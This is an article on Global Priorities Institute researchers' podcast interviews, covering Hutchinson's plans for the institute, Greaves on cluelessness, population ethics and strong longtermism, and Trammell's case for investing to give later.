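# Global Priorities Institute researchers on the 80,000 Hours Podcast and in public interviews

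## The institute, the podcast and their audience (2017–2025)

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Some give a tenth of their income to the best charities they can find, and some choose their careers by how much good they can do. Both groups need to know which problems and actions should come first. Global priorities research is the academic study of that question, and the University of Oxford had an institute for it, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), from 2018 to 2025.

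GPI's researchers wrote mostly for academic journals, but several also explained their work in long spoken interviews, usually on the 80,000 Hours Podcast. The nonprofit that runs the podcast, 80,000 Hours, has advised people since 2011 on how to have more social impact through their work.

### The life of the institute

Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher who had started out in the philosophy of physics, was GPI's founding director. Eva Vivalt, an economist on leave from the University of Toronto, later took over. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt credited Greaves with building a community of philosophers and economists, but thought the economics had so far been mostly theoretical and wanted more empirical work, a wider network of economists and a move into psychology.

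In its account of its own history, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) lists 20 academic workshops, two series of memorial lectures, a summer fellowship and a predoctoral programme in economics whose alumni went on to universities such as Stanford, MIT and the London School of Economics. Its publications cover topics including the ethics of future generations, animal welfare, charitable giving and risks from artificial intelligence. GPI closed at the end of July 2025. The institute gave no reason in that account, but wrote that interested researchers would carry on many parts of the work.

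### Hutchinson's plan for an academic wing

*Michelle Hutchinson hopes to shape the world* (Wiblin, Hutchinson and Harris, 2017) records the plan for all this from before the institute formally existed. It is a conversation between Robert Wiblin, the podcast's host, and Michelle Hutchinson, who was setting GPI up. Hutchinson had a doctorate in applied ethics and had run Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. In December 2017 the university did not yet recognise GPI as separate from the Future of Humanity Institute, the neighbouring Oxford centre that officially employed Greaves.

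Hutchinson described GPI as "at least the beginnings of the academic wing" of effective altruism. Academics had helped found the movement but had mostly worked on it in their spare time. Donors wanted answers quickly and universities work slowly, so the separation between the movement and academia made some sense. Hutchinson still thought the movement lost a great deal by it, because many of the people best able to do the research were in universities and would not leave. An academic who leaves academia, even briefly, may never get a top professorship.

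Hutchinson also saw a danger in staying apart from academia, based on what had happened to two older movements. Cryonics is the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, and molecular nanotechnology is the project of building machines at the scale of molecules. Both attracted press attention in the 1970s and then grew little. According to Hutchinson, their supporters had been dismissive of academics in the neighbouring sciences, cryobiology and chemistry, and had won publicity before much of the science was done. The academics took offence and tried to shut them out. She thought effective altruists, with quick answers and a lot of attention, could likewise annoy people who had spent decades on similar problems.

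The analogy is weak. Cryobiologists and chemists may have rejected the two movements because they thought the claims were false, in which case better manners would not have helped. Hutchinson did acknowledge that the failure might have had many causes. Her example of success was neoliberalism, a school of economics that had a poor reputation in the 1940s and 1950s, when its supporters worked deliberately to build a base in universities, and that was dominant by the 1970s. This example is weak for a similar reason, since other economic and political changes in those decades could also have contributed to its rise.

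Oxford requires every institute to belong to a faculty, and GPI belonged to philosophy. It had trouble hiring economists, who wanted to be in the economics department, where a post would count towards their careers. Hutchinson worried that outsiders would come to see the institute as "philosophy plus". The university would not let GPI sign a contract until it had the funds for the whole term, and a permanent post needed an endowment of around £5 million. To protect researchers' careers, GPI planned to ask for half their time on a shared agenda and leave them the other half for work that top journals were likely to publish.

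Hutchinson named articles in those journals as the main measure of success. The philosophers did well on that measure. GPI's final publication list includes papers by its own staff in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. The list also has papers in *Econometrica* and the *American Economic Review*, two of the most prestigious economics journals, but GPI's research affiliates wrote those, not its staff. The hiring problem of 2017 is probably part of the reason.

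Wiblin also asked what the institute would study. Hutchinson began with the question she thought people had worked on least, how to compare very different causes. Effective altruists often compare one life saved from malaria today with the many lives that averting a pandemic centuries from now might save. Hutchinson called this an apples-to-oranges comparison, because saving a life today also affects later centuries. If a child survives, the parents may decide against having another, and the population ends up about the same size as it would have been. Or the child may grow up and have children, and there may be more people at every later date. Comparing the malaria case with the pandemic requires some view on which of these happens.

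A prior question was whether such indirect effects should count at all. Effective altruists usually assume that they should, but medical ethicists mostly assume that it would be grossly unfair for a doctor to treat a social worker ahead of a corporate tax lawyer because of what each does for society. Hutchinson wanted to know whether the medical view was well founded. If so, effective altruists might have to weigh consequences differently.

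She also had more empirical questions, such as how far the results of a randomised trial in one place hold in another. Vivalt had already encountered this question when compiling studies of bed nets, deworming drugs and cash transfers. Vivalt had hoped to identify the best intervention for a given outcome, but the results varied too much to support such a conclusion.

### Expected value and credence

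In the Hutchinson interview, an example from Greaves introduces two ideas that nearly all the later interviews rely on. A shopper wonders whether buying a chicken affects how many chickens die. If the supermarket orders 50 more chickens each time it has sold 50, then 49 out of 50 purchases change nothing, and the fiftieth triggers an order for 50 birds.

The shopper cannot tell which purchase this one is, and so should have a credence of 1 in 50 that it is the fiftieth. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. To get the expected value of an act, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Counting in chickens, that gives:

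(49/50 × 0) + (1/50 × 50) = 1

In expectation, buying one chicken adds one chicken to the supermarket's orders, just as if the shop had ordered them singly.

Greaves was answering critics who say that effective altruists think too much about individuals. They argue that one person at a large protest makes no difference, and that only the group can sensibly ask what to do. The arithmetic shows how an individual can have a reason to join even when joining will most likely have no effect. Hutchinson added that individuals must still consider what other people are doing, since that affects the probabilities. Wiblin thought that what the individual should do and what the group should do could differ in contrived cases, but not in typical ones.

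The result depends on the shopper's credence. A shopper who knew that the supermarket had just placed its order would have a much lower credence, so the expected effect of that purchase would be smaller. In the chicken example, the probability is at least easy to state. In the interviews that followed, Greaves and others discussed choices where nobody knows what probability to use, or where the probability is tiny and the stakes are enormous.

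### How the podcast works

Wiblin started the podcast in 2017, by his own account out of laziness. He had been interviewing experts for articles about global problems, and putting the recordings online was less work than writing the articles. In a behind-the-scenes recording about four years later, he and the producer, Keiran Harris, described how they make the show. Guests can see the questions in advance and drop any they dislike. Afterwards they get a transcript and may cut or re-record what they said. Harris removes unproductive answers and often moves the liveliest part to the front.

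Wiblin called this "a very softball interview" and defended it. He argued that guests speak more freely when they know they can take a remark back, and that three hours is long enough to get past the material they repeat everywhere else. When he disagreed, he raised the objection once, let the guest reply and left the audience to judge. He had noticed one drawback, which was that listeners sometimes took his silence for agreement. He had also never staged a debate, which he attributed partly to cowardice.

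GPI's researchers also had a friendly host in Wiblin. He said that most episodes came from a longtermist perspective, which gives great weight to effects on the far future, because 80,000 Hours thinks longtermism is to some degree true. During a 2022 interview with a GPI philosopher, he told listeners that he was "pretty keen on utilitarianism", the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare. Hutchinson was an old friend of his who later joined 80,000 Hours, and she talks about its careers advice in two further episodes.

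Each episode has a web page with a full transcript and links to the papers discussed, so listeners can check spoken claims against the written arguments. Some episodes also advertised positions. Wiblin opened the Hutchinson interview by reading out vacancies for two philosophy fellowships and a temporary director of operations, and mentioned the fellowships again at the end. *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) begins with about two minutes on openings at GPI, including a head of research operations at £40,000 to £49,000 a year and summer visits for economists. Wiblin invited researchers at any stage, from master's students to emeritus professors, to write in.

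### The main interviews

Greaves returned two years after her first appearance, in Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Hilary Greaves on Pascal's mugging, strong longtermism*. By then 80,000 Hours had also released an interview with the philosopher Will MacAskill, one of GPI's first researchers. In Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to…*, the economist Philip Trammell argued for investing money now and giving it away much later. His argument has since led to a Patient Philanthropy Fund. The GPI philosophers Christian Tarsney and Andreas Mogensen followed, Tarsney in Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Christian Tarsney on future bias and a possible solution to moral fanaticism*, and Mogensen in Wiblin and Harris (2022), *Andreas Mogensen on whether effective altruism is just for consequentialists*. Mogensen's second interview,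 80,000 Hours' *Andreas Mogensen on what we owe 'philosophical Vulcans' and unconscious beings* (2025), came out nearly five months after GPI closed.

Two of the interviews appeared on other shows. Trammell discussed a working paper on artificial intelligence and the economy on Hear This Idea, in the episode *Phil Trammell on Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2021). David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University and a GPI affiliate, set out objections to longtermism in *David Thorstad*, an episode of Bio(un)ethical, the bioethics podcast that Pierson and Gibert (2025) write and edit.

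| Date | Guest and episode | Subject | Credited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2017 | Michelle Hutchinson, 80,000 Hours 16 | Plans for GPI | Wiblin and colleagues |
| 23 October 2018 | Hilary Greaves, 80,000 Hours 46 | Unforeseeable effects of our acts; comparing populations | Wiblin and Harris |
| 24 January 2020 | Will MacAskill, 80,000 Hours 68 | Whether our own time is uniquely important; a moral case against ever leaving the house | 80,000 Hours |
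| 17 March 2020 | Philip Trammell, 80,000 Hours 73 | Giving now or investing to give later | Wiblin and colleagues |
| 21 October 2020 | Hilary Greaves, 80,000 Hours 86 | The case for putting the far future first | Koehler and colleagues |
| 5 May 2021 | Christian Tarsney, 80,000 Hours 98 | Caring more about future than past experiences; tiny chances of enormous goods | Wiblin and Harris |
| 12 May 2021 | Philip Trammell, Hear This Idea 29 | Economic growth under advanced AI | Hear This Idea |
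| 8 September 2022 | Andreas Mogensen, 80,000 Hours 137 | Effective altruism for people who think rights and promises matter as well as outcomes | Wiblin and Harris |
| 11 February 2025 | David Thorstad, Bio(un)ethical 18 | Doubts about estimates of existential risk | Pierson and Gibert |
| 19 December 2025 | Andreas Mogensen, 80,000 Hours 232 | Whether beings without consciousness can matter morally | 80,000 Hours |

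Thorstad is not on the guest list in the 80,000 Hours archive, which covers 277 episodes up to July 2026. Tarsney and Mogensen raised serious doubts about longtermism on the show, so listeners heard more than the case for it. But Wiblin has admitted that he finds it hard to book guests to defend positions he doesn't find persuasive. He was talking about critics of markets, but the same may be true of critics of longtermism.

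### Who was listening

In the behind-the-scenes conversation, Wiblin estimated that "tens of thousands" of people had each heard many hours of the show. He guessed that these listeners had changed how they thought about their work and about politics, but said this would be hard to substantiate. He put the number of real enthusiasts at perhaps a couple of hundred worldwide.

The podcast's two makers differed a little on how much it had affected listeners' careers. Harris said that a lot of people had changed course directly because of listening. Wiblin, who had no figures available, called it a "nontrivial number" and added that many of them had also read the 80,000 Hours website or taken part in the wider movement. Wiblin's account is more believable, and it means that the podcast's own effect is difficult to isolate, let alone the effect of a handful of episodes with GPI researchers.

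Some evidence suggests that listeners liked the philosophy episodes. Wiblin introduced Mogensen in 2022 by saying that philosophers were the guests subscribers most consistently enjoyed, and in 2025 he told 80,000 Hours listeners that difficult philosophy episodes were often favourites. However, a host has an incentive to say this when introducing a philosopher. Harris named an episode about a colleague's mental health as the most popular up to the time of the behind-the-scenes conversation, judging by feedback and listening time.

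The podcast also did not reflect the movement evenly. Wiblin thought that global development received about half of effective altruists' donations but roughly a tenth of the episodes. The mismatch caused an argument when 80,000 Hours put ten episodes into a separate feed called *Effective Altruism: An Introduction*, with *Prof Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics* as the eighth. Critics objected that newcomers would think the selection represented the movement, though it had no episode on animal welfare or global development. Harris replied that the feed was meant to teach a way of thinking, and promised a second one on ten global problems.

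## Hilary Greaves on cluelessness, population ethics and the long-term future (2018–2020)

In interviews in 2018 and 2020, Hilary Greaves argued that the far future should determine many of our decisions, although we can foresee very little of it. Greaves also discussed how to compare futures in which different people would live.

### A dollar's change

Wiblin and Harris introduce the 2018 episode with a customer who leaves a busy coffee shop and notices that the change is a dollar short. Going back to the counter holds up the queue for a few seconds. The people in it then do everything slightly later that day, and so do the people they meet. Eventually the delay reaches a couple about to conceive. If conception happens a fraction of a second later, a different sperm fertilises the egg and a different child is born. That child affects the timing of other people's lives in turn, and after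 enough generations everyone alive is someone who would not have existed if the customer had let the dollar go.

Greaves's example in the conversation was helping an old lady across the road, which works in the same way. Greaves disagreed with some philosophers who conclude from such cases that anyone who cares about consequences can never know what to do. Going back for the dollar might lead to the birth of a future tyrant, but so might walking away, and for the same kind of reason. The customer should therefore give both possibilities the same credence, and they cancel out in the expected value. Only the foreseeable effects are left, such as the dollar and the irritation of the queue. Greaves calls cases like this simple cluelessness.

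Funding bed nets against malaria is different. As Hutchinson had pointed out, saving a child's life may change the size of later populations. There are reasons to think a larger population would be good in the long run, and quite different reasons, such as environmental damage, to think it would be bad. Faster economic growth, the example in the show notes, raises the same difficulty because it might make future societies more stable but might also bring dangerous technologies sooner. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness because the reasons on the two sides are not symmetrical, so we can't assume they cancel out.

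In 2020 Arden Koehler, a philosopher who co-hosted the second interview, suggested that we know nothing about the long run in the simple cases and a little in the complex ones. Greaves replied that the symmetry of the reasons matters, not how much we know.

### What donors can take from an estimate

Some invented numbers show why this matters to a donor. Suppose a donation for bed nets saves 200 lives now, and that its effect on later population will do either as much good as saving another 100,000 lives or as much harm as losing them. A donor who is 51% confident that the effect will be good gets an expected value of:

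200 + (0.51 × 100,000) − (0.49 × 100,000) = 2,200 lives

With 49% confidence, the answer is −1,800. A change in confidence of two percentage points, which no evidence could justify, turns an excellent donation into a harmful one.

The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates the known part of this sum, the 200 lives. Greaves told Wiblin that the unmeasured part will almost certainly be much larger, and that it is implausible to assume it comes to zero. Yet she gave to charities on GiveWell's recommendation, and thought a donor could defend doing so by making two judgements: that most of the important long-run effects come from the lives saved rather than side effects, and that saving lives is still good once those effects are included. A donor who thinks the world is overpopulated, and that this outweighs the good of saving lives, should not use GiveWell's figures in the usual way.

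The problem is worse for comparisons between causes. Greaves used to think donors could compare a malaria charity with an animal charity by deciding how many years of a cow's suffering matter as much as one human life. But that exchange rate does not help if the number of lives saved is only a proxy for a much larger unknown total. Donors would also need to know how much long-run value goes with each life saved and each year of suffering prevented.

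Greaves had no solution in 2018 beyond using sensible judgement and hoping it was sensible. The philosopher Amanda Askell had suggested our discomfort might be a sign that we should do more research before choosing. Greaves found this plausible, but doubted that a lifetime of gathering evidence would settle some of these questions.

### Comparing populations

Whether a larger population would be good is a question in population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people, or different people, exist. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, which leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. For example, a world of 10 billion people with 100 units of welfare each has a total of one trillion units. A world of 200 million billion people with 0.00001 units each, whose lives are barely worth living,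 has a total of two trillion units, so total utilitarianism ranks it as better.

Ranking outcomes by average welfare avoids this but has a worse result, as Wiblin pointed out. If everyone is living in misery, adding people whose lives are slightly less miserable raises the average, so it counts as an improvement under the theory.

Other philosophers hold that an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody, so creating a happy person is neither good nor bad. Greaves showed how one version of this idea leads to a contradiction. Suppose we could add the same person to the world with either 100 units of welfare or 50, without affecting anyone else. If each addition leaves the world exactly as good as before, the two resulting worlds must be equally good. But the person is better off with 100 units and nobody is worse off, so the world where they have 100 must be better.

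A different version counts only people who are alive now. Greaves called it completely crazy, since it would allow us to bury toxic waste that will torture everyone alive in a thousand years. Counting only the people who will exist whatever we decide does not help much, because almost any decision changes who will exist, as the coffee-shop example shows. The best theory of this kind that Greaves had seen was Christopher Meacham's, which matches the people in one outcome with counterparts in the other. His theory also has some implausible results, and mathematical proofs show that every consistent theory must.

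Greaves therefore settled on total utilitarianism, while accepting that reasonable people could disagree. She thought that how repugnant the repugnant conclusion seems might depend partly on how we picture a life barely worth living. It could be 80 years of mild pleasures, with bad music and a dull but adequate diet, or a very good life that lasts one second, or a life of wonderful and terrible things in which the good only just outweighs the bad. Wiblin added a fourth possibility, an ordinary human life whose ups and downs nearly balance. These examples may make the conclusion less shocking, but they don't show that it is true, and someone can picture any of the four and still prefer the smaller, happier world.

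### Whether existing can be better for someone

In 2020 Greaves discussed a question that underlies these theories, whether existing can be better for a person than never existing. Existence comparativism is the view that it can, and so the many people who feel lucky to have been born can be right. If so, human extinction would be worse for everyone who would otherwise have had a good life, and it becomes hard to reject something like total utilitarianism.

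Most philosophers who write on the question reject the view. Greaves told Koehler and colleagues that these philosophers' argument has two premises. The first is that whether one world is better for Rob than another does not depend on which world is real. The second is that nothing can be better or worse for Rob in a world where he doesn't exist. If existing were better for Rob, it would still have to be better for him in a world where he was never born, which the second premise rules out.

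Greaves and her co-author John Cusbert replied that the argument would also rule out comparisons that everyone accepts. For example, everyone agrees that the real world is better for Rob than one in which he got no education. But in a third possible world, where he was never born, nothing can be better for him, so by the first premise the real world can't be better for him than the one without education. At least one premise must therefore be false.

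The reply does not show which one. Koehler was inclined to drop the first, so that existing could be better for those who exist even if not existing would be worse for no one. Greaves preferred to doubt the second. The sentence "the average woman has 2.2 children" can be true even though there is no such woman, and "better for Rob" might likewise not mean what its grammar suggests. It might compare two possible lives, or a life with the absence of one. Koehler objected that an absence is not there to compare, and Greaves conceded that one could take either view. Cusbert and Greaves themselves disagreed about which view to favour in the end.

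### The case for strong longtermism

Much of the 2020 interview was about *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a 2019 working paper by Greaves and MacAskill that defends two claims. Axiological strong longtermism is the claim that, in a wide class of decisions, the option that is best in expectation is among the few with the best expected effects on the very long run. Deontic strong longtermism is the corresponding claim about what we ought to do. Greaves used "the very long run" to mean something closer to a million years than to ten.

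The argument starts from the number of people who may live in the future. Averaging over many scenarios, including some in which humanity settles other star systems, Greaves and MacAskill arrived at roughly 10^15 future people in expectation, or a million billion. An illustrative calculation, with invented figures apart from that one, shows what follows. Suppose a million dollars could save 200 lives through bed nets, or could lower the probability of human extinction by one in ten billion. The second option gives:

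10^15 × 1/10^10 = 100,000 additional lives in expectation

The two options would be equal if the million dollars lowered the probability by only one in five trillion.

This calculation treats creating a life as equal to saving one, and many people reject that. Greaves replied that extinction is only one example of a lasting change. The character of a world government with no competitors might last indefinitely, as might the values built into a very powerful artificial intelligence. If the same 10^15 people will live whatever we do, and the million dollars has a one in ten billion chance of preventing a regime that would make each life a tenth less valuable, the expected gain is worth 10,000 whole lives. Accepting this doesn't require thinking that creating people is good, because on every plausible theory it is better for people who will exist anyway to have better lives.

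The case survives without total utilitarianism, but in a weaker form, because the probability in that second calculation is much harder to defend. We know some of the ways humanity might die out, but hardly anyone knows how to make a government that may arise in 200 years less oppressive. Greaves said writing the paper had made it "painfully obvious" how much more speculative this part was, and that influencing average welfare in the far future might turn out to be too difficult. Greaves's fallback was to pay for research into the question, but there might be nothing worth funding once the research is done.

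A positive rate of pure time preference, which gives a benefit less weight only because it comes later, would defeat the argument. At 1% a year, a benefit in a thousand years counts about 1/21,000 as much as the same benefit today. Greaves said in 2018 that moral philosophers almost unanimously reject this kind of discounting.

Other listeners might prefer a safe bet, which Greaves said could mean two things. People who want to be sure that they personally make a difference should avoid work on extinction risk, since their contribution will almost certainly not determine whether humanity survives, but those who want to avoid very bad outcomes for the world should favour it. Wiblin added that bed nets are not a safe bet either, once we count their long-run effects.

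Greaves used an example about a promise to get from what is best to what we ought to do. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch shouldn't cancel for a better party, but should cancel to save a life. If the long-run stakes are enormous, they should likewise outweigh most ordinary duties. Koehler objected that duties can be weighty too, for example if helping the future meant keeping everyone in extreme poverty for 500 years. Greaves replied that most people face a milder choice: where to send money they have already decided to give away. The reply seems right for those people, but it limits the claim about what we ought to do to decisions of that kind.

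In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) later pointed out another limit, which is that the standard case for longtermism concerns a small set of risks and choices. That is much narrower than the "wide class" of decisions in the earlier definition.

### Does cluelessness count against both sides?

Koehler was surprised that the paper did not discuss cluelessness. Strong longtermism requires the expected long-run benefits of the best longtermist option to be much larger than the short-run benefits of its rivals. If nobody can say what the long-run benefits are, there may be no answer to whether they are larger.

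Greaves replied that cluelessness should make both convinced longtermists and people who favour the short term less confident. The total effect of bed nets is as unclear as that of trying to prevent extinction. Only the short-run part is clear, and Greaves thought it was wishful thinking to look at that part alone because it is easier to think about.

This is a strong reply to someone who claims that bed nets do more good overall. In the earlier example, a donor whose confidence ranges from 49% to 51% cannot say whether the donation is good or bad. Doubling the number of lives saved now to 400 only shifts the range to between −1,600 and 2,400, so a clear short-run benefit does not settle whether the donation is good overall. But the reply favors neither side, and a longtermist who recommends a particular project needs to show that it does more good.

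Andreas Mogensen emphasized this difficulty in "Maximal Cluelessness" (2021). Mogensen combined a range of credences with a permissive rule, on which an option is acceptable unless some alternative does better on every credence in the range. When long-run effects are obscure enough, this rule permits almost every option and no longer supports the usual rankings of causes among effective altruists. Using exact credences avoids this result, but the recommendation then depends on numbers that seem arbitrary. Greaves had deliberately left open which of these descriptions of our situation is correct.

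Koehler then suggested that, since morality is supposed to guide action, perhaps we should leave out effects that can't guide us. Greaves doubted that this would help, because even a student choosing a university can't foresee how the choice will turn out. Koehler replied that some choices are still safer than others, since uncertainty grows with time. Greaves agreed, but said that longtermists look for exceptions, where a change locks in and the uncertainty stops growing. This is their best answer to the objection that the far future is too uncertain to influence. But they still need to know which present actions make a good outcome more likely to lock in, and cluelessness applies to that as well.

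Greaves and MacAskill revised *The Case for Strong Longtermism* after the interview. The 2021 version has a section on cluelessness, which also discusses "conscious unawareness", our knowledge that there are possibilities we have not thought of. The final version is a chapter in Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection with contributions from supporters and critics. In the chapter, Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who want to improve the far future. These people might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and never have considered the benefits of science. We may be in a similar position. Greaves and MacAskill answer that we can only act on what we know, and that we can assign a probability and a value to "everything we haven't thought of".

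Some effective altruists have since objected that nobody knows what that value should be. For example, a donor might be deciding whether to support a campaign for solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. New technologies have often caused unforeseen harm, which is a reason to make the value negative. But people may notice the risks of acting more readily than the risks of doing nothing, which is a reason to make it positive. We have no principled way to weigh these reasons against each other, so complex cluelessness returns in the step meant to deal with it. The objection also applies to bed nets if the donor cares about all their effects, but not if the donor only wants to help people over the next few decades. To sustain her charge of wishful thinking against such a donor, Greaves would have to show why nobody may have that aim.

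### How listeners responded

Wiblin introduced the 2020 interview by saying that Greaves's first episode was one of the podcast's most popular, and that several people had told 80,000 Hours it was a key factor in a good career change. He gave no figures and didn't say what the changes were, so this is mainly evidence that the episode mattered a lot to a few people.

80,000 Hours included the episode in its ten-part introduction to effective altruism. On the series page, *Effective Altruism*, the organisation printed a comment it had chosen from a listener without philosophical training, who could follow the difficult questions and thought the episode was probably their favourite so far. In 80,000 Hours' forum post *Launching a new resource*, Wiblin and Harris mentioned that local groups were already using episodes of the show for discussion, but didn't name the episodes.

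In the replies to that post, one critic of the selection considered cutting Greaves's episode to make room for other causes, but decided to cut MacAskill's instead. A second commenter defended the emphasis on the long term, arguing in part that the most accomplished experts shared it, and listed Greaves among them. A third answered that the field was too young to have experts in the way that electrical work does.

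People in the movement read the paper too. In a 2021 forum post, *Thoughts on "The Case for Strong Longtermism"*, someone who had read it for a book or journal club called it the clearest and most thorough treatment they knew of. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research, describes the paper as one of two canonical defences of longtermism. Neither source mentions the interviews when explaining its assessment.

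The best sign that the podcast's audience had taken up Greaves's ideas is in the second interview, where Wiblin said that cluelessness was perhaps the biggest worry people raised with him when deciding whether to focus on the short or the long term. A listener had also written in to ask whether it was reasonable that almost everyone ignored the problem in practice. Greaves doubted that almost everyone did, since people increasingly warned against taking cost-benefit estimates literally. Greaves was more concerned about those who had taken the problem so seriously that they gave up trying to improve the world and looked after their own families instead.

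## Philip Trammell on giving now or later (2020–2026)

Philip Trammell, an economics graduate student at Oxford and a researcher at GPI, thought donors should ask when to spend their money before asking where it does the most good. He proposed that many of them invest it, possibly for centuries, and leave later trustees to give it away, an approach he calls patient philanthropy. In March 2020 Wiblin told listeners that this might turn out to be one of the biggest ideas to come out of effective altruism.

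### Three reasons to wait

The simplest reason is compound returns. If a donor invests $1,000 at 5% a year, the fund grows to:

1,000 × 1.05^100 ≈ $131,500 after 100 years

1,000 × 1.05^200 ≈ $17.3 million after 200 years

The show notes round the first figure to $125,000. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that the US stock market had done better than this, averaging over 7% a year after inflation for a century. Wiblin objected that such averages leave out countries like Russia, where shareholders lost everything. Trammell agreed, and he had used lower returns in his paper for that reason.

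Later donors should also know more. Two hundred years ago nobody could have paid for malaria nets, because the nets did not exist and nobody knew about germs. Howie Lempel, Wiblin's colleague and co-host, replied that a thoughtful donor in the 1960s might well have put money to good use on smallpox or nuclear war. Trammell suspected that this was hindsight, because we can now pick out the people of the 1960s who turned out to be right, but we don't know which of today's donors will look as wise in 50 years.

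Finally, a more important moment may be coming. Trammell gave the example of a convention to write the constitution of a world government after a third world war. A single lobbyist there who cared about the distant future might achieve more than any number of lobbyists today.

### Why patience should pay

Investing to give later does more good only if the fund grows faster than the cost of doing good. That cost rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar helps a rich person less than a poor one. Trammell argued that investments will nearly always grow faster than this cost, because most asset owners have a pure time preference (they are impatient) and so won't lend or invest without an extra return for waiting.

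Suppose the cost of producing the same benefit rises 4% a year, and investments return 6%. The difference of about two percentage points compensates impatient investors for waiting. A donor who doesn't mind waiting gives up nothing to earn it, and can do nearly seven times as much good by giving after a century and about 45 times as much after two.

For example, if a hundred-year lease on a piece of land costs 90% of the price of owning it outright, someone can buy the land, sell the lease and pay only 10% of the full price to own the land from year 100 onwards. A discount rate of 2.3% a year produces that price, since 1.023^100 is roughly 10. At the same rate, owning the land from year 200 onwards costs 1% of the full price.

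But impatience may not account for all of the 2.3%, which is the gap between the rate at which buyers discount future rents and the rate at which they expect rents to grow. Some of the discount may reflect fear of war or confiscation, which a patient owner is exposed to as well. The size of the bargain depends on how much of the discount comes from impatience, and the price of a lease doesn't show how much that is.

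Trammell tested the argument on a deliberately bad use of the money, in which poverty has disappeared and the fund can only give cash to ordinary investors in rich countries. With growth of 2% a year, those investors will be about 250 times richer in 279 years, while a fund earning 4.4% will have grown 165,000-fold. On his assumptions, giving them the money would create slightly more welfare than giving the original sum to the world's poorest people today. He didn't recommend doing this. The example fails if extra money eventually stops making people better off, or if helping the badly off matters more in itself.

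### The hinge of history

In 2011 Derek Parfit wrote that we live at the hinge of history, because what people do in the next few centuries will determine whether humanity survives. If he was right, a donor who waits could miss the most important opportunity there will ever be.

MacAskill was sceptical of the idea when he discussed it with Wiblin and Harris (2020) in January 2020, in *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*. He distinguished two versions. The first is that we live in a single short period that settles nearly everything that happens afterwards. For example, an artificial intelligence might rapidly become far more capable than people, and its values, or those of whoever controlled it, would then shape the whole future. MacAskill thought it would be extraordinary if we lived in such a period, and that we should have a low credence in it without very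 strong arguments. The second version is that now is when a longtermist's resources do the most good if spent directly. He expected their effectiveness to rise and fall over time, and thought it would be surprising if the peak were today.

Wiblin put numbers on the argument when he talked to Trammell. If humanity might last another million centuries, the probability that ours is the most pivotal could start at one in a million, and raising it very far would take a great deal of evidence. Critics including Toby Ord and Carl Shulman had answered that earlier centuries deserve a higher starting probability, partly because they have more of the future left to influence. Wiblin was inclined to start at about 1% and thought the evidence might raise it to 10%.

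Andreas Mogensen later criticised MacAskill's arguments in a reply, "The Hinge of History Hypothesis", and found MacAskill's definition of an influential time ambiguous. The definition matters to donors because a time can be pivotal even if money is of little use. Trammell gave the example of the Cuban missile crisis, when a president could do far more than a philanthropist.

Trammell considered the dispute over whether this is the most important century a distraction. He argued that a fund will probably lose its money or its purpose eventually, so its donors only have to choose among the times before that happens. Spending now might be right only if this century is the most important of the next ten, which is a much weaker claim than its being the most important ever. But a pivotal period lasting 400 years would not be enough to justify spending today, because a donor could invest for 350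 years and then spend vastly more while the period was still under way.

That last argument works only if humanity is still around in year 350, and Parfit worried that it might not be. Trammell answered that if everyone knows there is a 1% chance of extinction each year, lenders will demand about 1% more interest, which roughly compensates the donor for the risk. When a listener later questioned this, he granted that his assumptions might not hold and that a higher risk could then be a reason to spend more. He also thought interest rates had hardly moved during the missile crisis, because people didn't know how dangerous it was. A donor who sees a danger that investors have missed gets no such compensation, and people who worry about AI often believe they are in that position.

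### How a fund could fail

A fund meant to last several centuries has to survive governments, courts and its own trustees. Trammell described an American named Holden who changed his name to Holdeen and set up a trust to enrich his descendants in a thousand years. His children sued, arguing among other things that the trust would take over the world, and the judge let them have the money. Waqfs, the charitable endowments of Islamic law, did much better. By Trammell's recollection, they came to own more than a tenth of the economy in places such as Egypt and Persia, and in some cases more than a fifth, and carried out their missions well enough before confiscation or the First World War ended most of them.

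Trammell guessed, from a quick look at institutions that had clear values and meant to last, that about 0.5% a year lost their money or drifted from their founders' aims. At that rate, 37% of funds would still have their money and be serving those aims after 200 years. The guess is probably too low, since the institutions people remember are mostly the ones that lasted. A somewhat higher rate would not undermine the argument for waiting, but Trammell accepted that waiting is no longer worthwhile once the annual risk exceeds the return to patience.

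He also argued that being unsure about such rates helps the case for waiting. Suppose investments will return either 0% or 10% a year for a century, with equal probability. The expected value of a dollar is:

(0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 1.10^100) ≈ $6,900

A guaranteed return of 5% a year would yield only $131. The average is so high because returns are high in half the cases, though in the other half the donor gains nothing by waiting a century.

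Some funds fail by sticking to their founders' wishes. The Rhodes scholarships were at first only for white men, and ScotsCare, a charity for poor Scots in London, may now have more money than it can use on them. Trammell had no neat solution. A donor who is certain of a simple moral theory can write it into the charter and make it easy to sue trustees who depart from it. Anyone less certain has to let trustees change their minds, which they may do for bad reasons. He relayed MacAskill's suggestion to replace a committee one member at a time, which might slow the drift in its values but wouldn't show whether a particular change was an improvement.

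### When to start spending

Wiblin worried that a movement that only ever invested and recruited would look like a Ponzi scheme. Trammell replied that the movement would have to start spending once it got big enough, because each further dollar would then do less good.

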